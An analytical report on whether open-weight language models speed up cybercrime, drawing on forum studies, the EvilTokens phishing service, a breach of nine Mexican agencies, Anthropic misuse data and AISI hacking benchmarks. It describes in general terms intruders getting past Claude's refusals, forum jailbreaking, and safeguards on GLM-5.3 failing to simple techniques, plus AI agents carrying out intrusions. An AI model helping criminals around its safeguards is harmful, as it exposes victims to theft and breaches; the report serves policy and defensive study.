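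The Llama models were also not new or especially capable. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the same month GPT-4o-mini came out, and Llama 3.3 that December, 19 and 14 months before EvilTokens opened. This delay is poor evidence for the speed claim, since a seller waiting only for a free model could have started much earlier. Hosted models could already read emails and draft replies in 2023.

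GPT-4o-mini was already processing stolen mail in the same service. It could presumably have extracted payment details too, since summarising a company's correspondence is an ordinary office task. Drafting the fraudulent emails with it would have been riskier because OpenAI might have noticed a pattern. But criminals had been getting closed models to write phishing emails since 2023, as the many wrappers around those models show.

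Criminals have used closed models in much more conspicuous crimes. Check Point Research describes an intruder who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude Code to help with the hacking and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data taken from the servers, a task close to the one EvilTokens used Llama for. Claude refused at first, but the intruder got around the refusals. Another group stole API keys from customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Groq. Check Point Research says the group probably did this to make later crimes appear to come from those customers.

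If Meta alone had withheld its models, the effect would probably have been very small, because the sellers could have used an open-weight model from another developer. Mistral's Mixtral had been available since 2023, and by 2026 forum users were recommending Chinese open-weight models.

If no developer had released anything comparable, the sellers would have had a harder time keeping the service running. Every customer's requests carried the same built-in instructions for avoiding refusals, so a company that learned to recognise them could have blocked the whole service at once. The sellers would then have had to revise the instructions and open new accounts, perhaps repeatedly, which could have interrupted the service and raised their costs. With only a few developers to choose from, they might also have run out of alternatives. But Groq could have recognised the instructions too, so the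 extra protection would have come from having fewer hosts and no private copies, and from OpenAI's monitoring if it really was closer.

On this evidence, open weights made EvilTokens somewhat easier to run and potentially harder to cut off, but a similar service could probably have opened at about the same time without them. This conclusion is stronger for the spring of 2026 than for later months, because researchers have not established which models the later features used.

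### A replaceable part in a larger product

EvilTokens supports the packaging claim much better than the criminal chatbots do. It had hundreds of paying customers and ran on identified open-weight models. Some customers evidently paid more than once, since there were more payments than paying addresses. They got phishing pages, a control panel and customer support. mnemonic's *EvilTokens*, another security company's analysis, says such kits attract more criminals by packaging "infrastructure, delivery, and operator convenience". Sellers had packaged all of these for years before they added language models.

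Much of this product was ordinary software, as shown by ARToken, a control panel that Cisco Talos found while investigating phishing against one of its clients. Talos linked it to EvilTokens through shared infrastructure and identical ways of communicating with the server, and CyberScoop describes it as an affiliate. ARToken had more than 80 functions. Its users could read and send mail from victims' accounts, watch every stolen mailbox for chosen keywords, open victims' files, import access stolen with other tools, and share access with other criminals.

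None of the ARToken functions that Talos lists involves a language model. ARToken's users may still have had access to EvilTokens' AI in another way, but the panel would have been useful without it. Michael Kelley of Talos told CyberScoop that the panel seemed "more fleshed out and polished" than earlier products of its kind.

An ARToken email from April 2026 shows what this sort of fraud requires. The sender posed as a Wisconsin contractor and asked a life-sciences company about unpaid invoices. The contractor really was one of the company's suppliers, so the criminals had learned of the relationship. A model could have found it in a stolen mailbox within minutes, but a patient criminal could have found it by reading or searching the mail. Either way, the criminals still needed a way to send the message and a fake page to trick the victim.

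Device-code phishing also continued after EvilTokens closed. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) reports that Huntress traced one operation against 305 organisations in November. The report doesn't connect the operation to EvilTokens or to any language model.

When Microsoft closed EvilTokens, its sellers were working on tools for Gmail and for Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. For each new system, they had to work out how to get into it, make new phishing pages and keep everything running when the provider changed its defences. Replacing Llama would probably have meant opening an account with another AI company and rewriting some instructions.

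## Do these tools turn amateurs into capable criminals?

EvilTokens made a fraud easier to commit, as phishing kits had done before, but it didn't give its customers the skills to break into a network or write malware. Some people expect AI to provide those skills too, so that beginners can commit crimes that used to take years of practice. If beginners succeed with AI before established groups take it up, the claim about order is right.

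The evidence is mixed. A large study of underground forums found that beginners gained very little from AI. But the person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies in the winter of 2025–26 worked alone with AI's help, and Anthropic says that people no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks.

### Three years of talk on crime forums

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

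Two researchers then read 3,203 of these threads. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that their software had identified. An open-weight language model picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI coding or hacking, though about a fifth of its picks were irrelevant. This selection should have favoured success stories, so if many beginners had learned to write malware with a chatbot, some of them would probably have appeared in the sample.

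The researchers found no significant evidence of such successes with criminal chatbots. Most posts about these products asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the code didn't work. The apparent developers of one product said on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known jailbreak.

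Talk of criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and users mostly discussed jailbreaking mainstream products instead. By the end of that year they were struggling to find jailbreaks that lasted longer than a week. Some fell back on open-weight models that they could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change. But these models were slow, needed a lot of computing power and gave much poorer results.

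Beginners usually had an easier option than asking a chatbot, because the forums are full of ready-made attack scripts, which sellers often give away once they have become less effective. Somebody who can't program has little reason to get a chatbot to write a new script, and no way of telling whether it will work. One forum user warned that people who didn't understand code wouldn't know which part had broken, or even how to ask the chatbot to fix it.

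People who could already program gained the most. They used chatbots to explain error messages and write routine code, often for a legitimate job or a hobby, though they had to use some of the time they saved to check the results. Experienced members mocked cruder efforts. When one user posted a method for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to disguise malware, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst would only need to work an hour a day.

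AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Their operators had automated much of the work long before ChatGPT. Language models gave them more varied text that platforms found harder to recognise as automated, but people still had to edit it and manage the accounts. Some of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

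Hughes and colleagues also found that newcomers to forums valued the company, reputation and sense of belonging that came with learning from other hackers, as well as the instructions. A chatbot can't offer these social benefits, even if it answers questions about crime.

### Wide adoption in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The total grew by 77,395 in seven months, compared with 97,895 in the previous three years. The researchers do not explain the jump, and some of it may come from changes in what the archive collected. They read 575 threads from the enlarged set.

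From January 2026, after years of patchy experiments, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software an illegal business needs. But Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who already had the skills used it effectively. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Complaints that AI-written projects had become hard to maintain also became much more common.

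Finishing a program didn't guarantee an income either. Members announced that they had completed projects with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Many reported falling prices for software work, presumably because so many other people could now do it. In one typical discussion of personal finances, members mentioned doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

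These findings count against the claim that the tools spread from amateurs to organised sellers, because skilled members were the first to use AI coding tools effectively and many beginners tried them without success. However, some of the skilled members were hobbyists who were good programmers, so the study is better evidence about skill than about that order.

AI could also increase the number of capable criminals without making amateurs more capable. Hughes and colleagues suggest that if programmers lose their jobs because of AI, some may turn to fraud and cybercrime. They think this may prove to be AI's most important effect on crime.

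### "Stand-alone complex" and "vibercrime"

Before looking at the evidence, Hughes and colleagues described two hypothetical futures to set upper and lower limits on how much AI might change cybercrime. They named the upper one the "stand-alone complex", after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, sellers offer a single product that does the work of a whole criminal gang. AI agents do most of that work, and one customer can run the operation for passive income. Some human labour would remain, because jury-rigged tools break and defenders respond. Operators would also compete more fiercely for the same hacked computers, servers and customers.

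In the more modest scenario, "vibercrime", criminals adopt AI piecemeal and their businesses stay much as they are. A skilled programmer can look after more projects at once. So many beginners can also produce working software that they flood the market with fragile tools they don't understand.

The researchers found elements of both vibercrime and the stand-alone complex, on a much smaller scale. AI coding has become routine, as in vibercrime, but the skill barrier has not dropped. The large networks of bots and spam websites look a little like the stand-alone complex, though they grew out of existing automation. EvilTokens came closer, but its customers still had to supply targets and find a way to collect the money.

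### Who doesn't post on public forums

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and organised gangs. Some users may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube, and others may keep profitable methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful method usually leads to a market in tools, guides and services, and they found no such market for AI agents that run criminal servers or launder money. This argument is reasonable for methods that can be sold to many people, but weaker for an intruder who breaks into a few organisations and doesn't need customers.

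The study's automated counts are also unreliable. The software that grouped threads by topic left many unclassified, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI. The language model labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, which would have been the most direct evidence of beginners making progress. But the researchers read the threads, found that the model's detailed labels were nearly always wrong, and disregarded them. The main conclusions therefore rest on the researchers' own reading. These conclusions fit an earlier study of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which, according to Hughes and colleagues, found very little successful adoption of criminal AI products.

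The forums also provided little direct evidence about AI in business fraud. Hughes and colleagues think this activity belongs mainly to more professional groups.

### Do people fall for phishing written by AI?

Researchers have tested AI-written phishing on volunteers, so their evidence doesn't depend on what criminals choose to post. Heiding and co-authors published two early studies in 2024. One examined how language models could write and detect phishing emails, and the other showed that the models could gather information about individuals and use it to personalise a campaign.

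*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reported a newer trial with 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, 268 in total, and a server recorded who opened the links. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email. The 91 emails written by Meta's models got eight clicks, while the 73 written by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models got none. The models wrote different emails, so the gap may reflect a few good ideas for emails more than any general difference in persuasiveness.

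The trial shows that AI can write phishing emails that work on some people. Nobody in the trial received a phishing email written by a person, so we can't tell from it whether the AI emails work better. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more cautious than usual. The researchers counted anyone who clicked as compromised, but a real phisher would still have had to get a password or a payment.

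More recent studies have asked people how they would judge or respond to emails instead of counting clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed one group AI-written emails and another group real phishing emails from an industry collection, along with some harmless messages, and asked how suspicious each one seemed. For ethical reasons, the study did not test the emails on the people they targeted. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), workers read emails with varying amounts of detail about their jobs and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Such answers are useful for comparing emails, but people may behave differently when a message arrives while they are busy.

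None of these experiments tested whether AI helps amateurs, since the researchers produced the emails themselves. Beginners also don't have to write their own messages, because phishing tools have included ready-made ones since AOHell in 1995. AI probably helps more when a stock message won't work, such as when a criminal has to write in a foreign language or keep up a long conversation with the victim. Heiding and Lermen argue that these abilities used to require a sophisticated, well-resourced operation.

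### One intruder and nine government agencies

The breach in Mexico is the strongest evidence that AI has made individual criminals more capable. The intruder used two hosted models, Claude Code and GPT-4.1, to reach tax records, patient files, the civil registry and electoral systems.

Researchers later recovered records from servers the intruder had controlled. Check Point Research reports that the records contained 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. These records are much better evidence than an advertisement or a laboratory demonstration, because they show AI doing a large share of the work in a real and serious crime.

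The records don't show how skilled the intruder was beforehand. Without AI, an experienced hacker might have managed a similar breach more slowly or against fewer agencies, while an amateur might not have managed it at all. The intruder got past Claude's refusals and divided the work sensibly between two models, which suggests at least some experience with AI. Check Point Research compares the operation's reach to that of an advanced team, but this describes how much one person did and would be true whether that person was an expert or a beginner.

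According to Check Point Research, every operation in its report was discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, never through the victims' defences. The known cases are therefore likely to leave out careful criminals, which may make AI-assisted intruders look less professional than they are.

### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, including people who never post on a forum. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher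 rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found that its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means it accounted for about 8% of the variation. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20. Anthropic concluded that AI can now do technical work inside a hacked network for people who don't know how to do it themselves.

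These figures are the best statistical evidence that amateurs benefit, but they measure how people used Claude, not what they achieved. Guru and colleagues explain that a high score means a case is concerning, but does not predict a successful attack. A beginner could ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably excluded many beginners who asked a few questions and gave up. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

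Few people used Claude for the hardest parts of an intrusion. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had the highest average scores. Guru and colleagues say that people with low or moderate skill increasingly used AI in live operations during the second half of the year, but do not report how many succeeded.

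Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated criminals may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other companies' models or open-weight ones. If so, the people who gain most from open release may be skilled criminals who appear in neither Anthropic's data nor the forum study.

### A hacktivist, an extortion group and two students

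Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual cases in more detail. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine of stolen personal data, so that anyone could look up people connected with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. Anthropic says that a year earlier, operations like this would have needed many skilled people.

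Anthropic uses the case to argue that AI can turn low-level activists into advanced attackers. But the company infers how much AI helped from the campaign's scale and speed, and does not report what this person could do without it. The activist used custom software and a previously undocumented flaw in a common website system. AI helped with both, but somebody still had to recognise that they were worth pursuing.

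Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established extortion group, provide a clearer example of AI replacing knowledge. They often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left Claude to work out where the valuable data was. One of them stole data belonging to about 200 organisations through a single software company, with AI agents doing almost all the work. But the group already had ways to sell data and extort its victims, so these affiliates were not amateurs starting from nothing.

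Another operation included two undergraduates in China, but they were hardly beginners. Both studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

Anthropic warns that these cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them. Evidence from other laboratories doesn't settle the question. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks, but that count doesn't show how skilled the members were. Google's discovery of malware that sends prompts to Gemini doesn't show how skilled the people behind it were either.

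### How both can be true

AI can help a competent person do the work of a team, or a beginner do the work of a competent person. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from conflating these two benefits. The forums contain good evidence that AI helps skilled people, but very little that it helps beginners. The Mexican breach and most of Anthropic's cases are compatible with this, because they show how much one person accomplished without showing that the person was unskilled.

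Even if hundreds of beginners give up for every one who succeeds, that one could still do a great deal of harm, such as breaking into nine agencies. Researchers who read a sample of forum posts are likely to miss such a person, whereas an AI company looks for accounts like theirs. The forum study is therefore a better guide to what usually happens when a beginner tries AI, and the company reports to the worst that can happen.

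How much AI helps amateurs also depends on the type of crime. In phishing, kits and services had already taken over the skilled work, so there was little left for AI to make easier. By contrast, no script covers every network, because each is arranged differently. An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar network and adjust its next step, so it may help a beginner break in more than a ready-made tool would. Hughes and colleagues found little discussion of agents beyond bots and routine administration, so their study is weaker evidence about agents than about chatbots that write code.

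Timing explains less than it might seem to, because beginners on the forums were still struggling in the extended data, which runs to July 2026 and covers the months after the Mexican breach. The breach did begin just as the main forum data ended, and the agents available in 2026 were much better than the chatbots of 2023.

The available evidence suggests that professionals used AI agents for hacking before amateurs did, and none of it shows amateurs succeeding first. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out much of an espionage campaign on its own. The company says this method has since spread to every type of attacker it investigates, including lone individuals. The order is still uncertain because these dates reflect when somebody noticed an operation, not when criminals first tried the method. Check Point Research describes a criminal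 hacking operation that had been running since September 2025 and used Claude, but it is unclear when the operation started using it.

### The missing experiment

A good experiment would compare beginners and experts on the same task, with and without AI. Biologists have already run one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who didn't, with experts, and with the models working alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the trial had 57 novices and that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. It also lists a 2025 Anthropic trial in a physical laboratory, with eight people, that found no evidence of a benefit. That trial was tiny and used an older model, but people may still do much better on computer exercises without being able to complete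 the practical work.

Hacking competitions are the nearest equivalent in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that AI helped a novice get started by structuring an unfamiliar task. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined whether experience with AI affected people's scores in a live contest. But contestants work on problems that have a solution and are told when they have found it, while a criminal has to choose a target, avoid detection and find a way to profit without knowing whether any of it will work.

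A more decisive trial would take place on a realistic copy of a company's network, with defenders who respond. One group of beginners would have only free, public scripts and guides. A second group would also have an open-weight model, and a third would have a hosted model instead. Experienced testers would attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. If beginners with a model could complete an intrusion that beginners with only the scripts and guides could not, AI would have made amateurs more capable. If only the experts improved, the forum study's account would be right. Comparing results between the two models would show how much open release added.

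Researchers would still need evidence from real crimes, because a trial can't show who will choose to offend. AI companies could publish results, including failed attacks, for a random sample of banned accounts instead of the most striking cases. Police could record what arrested hackers could do before they used AI, based on their earlier offences, work history and computer files. A growing share of successful intrusions by people who previously lacked the skills would be strong evidence that AI was creating new criminals.

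## Where does the comparison fail because a model is not a fixed kit?

A phishing kit does the same thing every time until somebody edits its files. AI models differ from kits in six ways that affect the prediction. Some of these differences suggest that AI misuse will spread faster than phishing did, and others suggest that it will need fewer sellers or favour criminals with more money.

### One job or many

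A general model can help with almost every stage of a crime, whereas a kit that imitates a bank's login page can only collect that bank's logins. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which examined the hacker's files, found that he often gave Claude only vague instructions. Claude looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the code had worked and collected the data.

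This hacker does seem to have been an amateur, since he revealed his full name by editing his CV on the hacked computer he was using for his attacks. The case is therefore better evidence than the Mexican breach that AI can make up for missing skills. It doesn't show that amateurs came first, because Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, and Anthropic described AI-run espionage by a suspected state-sponsored group that same month.

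The case also counts against the packaging claim. Phishers pay sellers to assemble the parts of a fraud, but this hacker did not need a criminal product because a general model can do much of that work on request.

Models can also do jobs that their developers tried to prevent. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. Yet in December the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found K3.1 Pro better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model it had tested. Removing the data may still have made the model somewhat worse at hacking, since AISI's result doesn't show how well it would have done with the full data.

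Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the existing Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cut presumably affected only this later stage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite evidence that removing harmful material from the first stage of training works better, although developers struggle to find all of it. They also point out that strong coding skills are useful to both programmers and attackers. A company that wants to sell a good coding model can't easily stop it from being useful for attacks.

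Sometimes a model can give criminals what a phishing kit does by a completely different method. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the updates reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For about $1,000 of computing, it worked out the flaws behind them and built a web page that could steal files and saved logins from anyone who visited. The method worked on six recent versions of Firefox. Victims only had to open the page, whereas a phishing kit depends on them typing in a password. The attacker would still have to get people to the page, as the buyer of a phishing kit does.

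Defenders can tell fairly well from a kit's purpose which crimes will follow its release. They can't predict the uses of a general model nearly as well, and one model may help with several crimes at once. This makes rapid misuse more likely than the phishing precedent suggests.

### New models in old wrappers

Phishing kits improve only when somebody works on them, and often nobody does. Their methods of evading security scanners hardly changed between 2020 and 2023. The seller of a wrapper can improve the product by switching to a newer model that another company has paid to train. A seller who used Kimi K3 in July 2026 could have switched in October to K3.1 Pro, which scored 61% on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, compared with 56% for K3.

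Sellers who use closed models get most improvements first. Those who depend on open weights have to wait out the capability lag, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured for hacking in July 2026. AISI used 70 short tasks, including breaking into websites, analysing compiled programs and finding flaws in software. It graded them by the experience a person would need:

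| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It compared average success rates to find which closed model each open-weight model matched, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

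AISI put the current lag at four to seven months. The seven-month figure comes from a different kind of test, in which the model attempts a whole attack on a simulated network. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that wasn't among the best even at the time.

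AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill to get past a particular defence, or it may have failed to keep to a long plan. A wrapper's seller could help with planning by dividing the attack into smaller jobs, but would probably have to wait for a better model if the skill was missing.

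The lag extends beyond hacking. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability, on which the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind in early 2026.

### Kimi K3 and its successors

Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. Kimi K3 came out in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and found it better than GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, but well behind the newest closed ones (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

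Part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious attack makes the browser run any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 had probably done less than half the work by step 17. Kimi K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

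That one success shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly defended network once somebody has given it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulation had a planted route, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The assessors turned off the closed models' main safeguards to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who couldn't get past the closed models' safeguards, Kimi K3 may have been the more useful choice despite its lower scores.

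GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to show that ability. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but other tests also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks to attempt. It completed three at least once, the most for any open-weight model Irregular had tested, though still behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag than Anthropic's dates suggest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months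 behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. AISI tested both models on three new simulations with stronger security, and K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. In one simulation, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to tell models this close apart, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

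AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July:

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Several | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulations | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three harder simulations | 4–5 months, from the release dates |

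The best closed models had already become more capable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published a week earlier, reported that these two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulation in every completed run. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve it.

Criminals who use open-weight models can therefore expect regular improvements without doing any research. Nothing similar happened in phishing, so the phishing precedent probably understates how much AI misuse tools will improve. But the same measurements weaken the claim that open release comes before misuse, because criminals who can get into a closed model have each new ability months earlier.

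Better models also don't automatically lead to more crime. In the spring of 2026, EvilTokens was still using Llama models from 2024, presumably because they were good enough for reading stolen mail. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert recalls arguing that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos, yet had caused little visible change more than a month after its weights were released. He expected open release to accelerate existing trends in hacking and thought predictions of disaster were exaggerated.

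Lambert became less confident after "Black October", when researchers disclosed many serious software flaws, but he largely stood by the argument. He pointed out that even the Firefox attack would be only one step in a real crime. But a month is a short time to judge by, because companies may not discover or report an intrusion until much later.

### Old kits and old weights

Phishing kits go out of date when a company redesigns its login page or defenders learn to block them, but a copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 should work as well in 2030 as it does now, and nobody can withdraw it. By contrast, three of the criminal chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they ran on. AISI counts the permanence of open weights as a benefit for lawful users, who can build on a model without worrying that its developer will change it.

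A model can also adapt to some changes in its targets. Mozilla's updates would presumably stop each of the Firefox attacks, but GLM-5.3 could analyze the next set of fixes and attempt new attacks. Somebody with an old phishing kit has to find and repair the outdated parts themselves.

Weights do become less useful to criminals as defenders get better models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Once they fix a flaw, an older model can't exploit it on computers that have the update, but many computers don't get updates promptly. Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and thinks the hacker with 14 victims could have used Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer. Nobody has reported testing this, but it is plausible for poorly defended companies.

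Persistence is therefore a greater concern for models than for kits, at least where targets are slow to improve. It is greatest for sexual abuse images, because an image generator doesn't have to get past anyone's defences. One from 2022 can still produce everything it could then.

### Fewer copied traces

Researchers could trace phishing kits because phishers copied code from one another, often using identical files. Language models vary their output, so two customers who ask for the same email will usually get different wording. A filter that looks for known phrases will miss many of these emails.

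Developers can mark what their models produce, for example with a hidden statistical pattern in the text. But Bengio and colleagues say fairly simple changes can remove or forge these marks, and that companies use them inconsistently. A criminal with a private copy of a model has no reason to add one.

Investigators can follow other traces despite this variation, so it protects criminals less than it might seem to. Cisco Talos connected ARToken to EvilTokens through the servers they shared. Wrappers send the same hidden instructions with every conversation, and Lin and colleagues could often recognise a model from its answers. AI agents can also leave very detailed records. A phishing kit on a hacked server shows what its user installed, whereas the files from the Mexican breach contained more than 1,000 of the intruder's requests and the commands that followed.

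But investigators get those records only if they find the right computer. This difference mainly makes the spread of misuse harder to measure. Researchers can estimate how widely phishers share a kit by collecting copies, but they have no equivalent method for a model that criminals run privately. A shortage of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for models than for kits.

### What it costs to run a model

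A phishing kit runs on any cheap web server, including one the phisher has hijacked. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which are chips for AI work. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, this is because the model runs more efficiently when many chips have fast connections to one another. Northflank (2026), another cloud company, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum.

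Tests by companies with hardware to sell or rent show that a determined user can run Kimi K3 on far fewer than the recommended 64 accelerators. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its MI355X chips, though it wasn't aiming for top speed. The chips need plenty of memory, and Spheron, which rents out computing power, warns that the model won't load on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Hyperstack ran it on 32 older Nvidia H100 chips, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started.

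At $64 an hour, those 32 chips would cost about $46,000 for 30 days, more than six times RaccoonO365's known monthly revenue. EvilTokens took in about $120,000 a month and could have paid, but one model would have taken more than a third of its income. An extortion group that needed privacy for a single day would pay about $1,500.

Most criminals would find it much cheaper to pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated what one run of "The Last Ones" would cost at the developers' advertised prices, if the model used its full allowance of 100 million tokens:

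| Model | Weights | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

These prices are per attempt, successful or not, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its costs may have differed.

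Open-weight models are clearly cheaper, but even $85 is very little for a serious criminal, and someone with a stolen API key pays nothing. The saving matters more to people who attack thousands of targets and expect most attempts to fail.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost of K3.1 Pro in AISI's newest test at about $42 per successful run. At that price, a criminal would have to complete about 1,100 successful runs a month before renting Hyperstack's chips became cheaper. Cost therefore pushes most users of the largest open-weight models towards hosting companies, which can monitor them and close their accounts.

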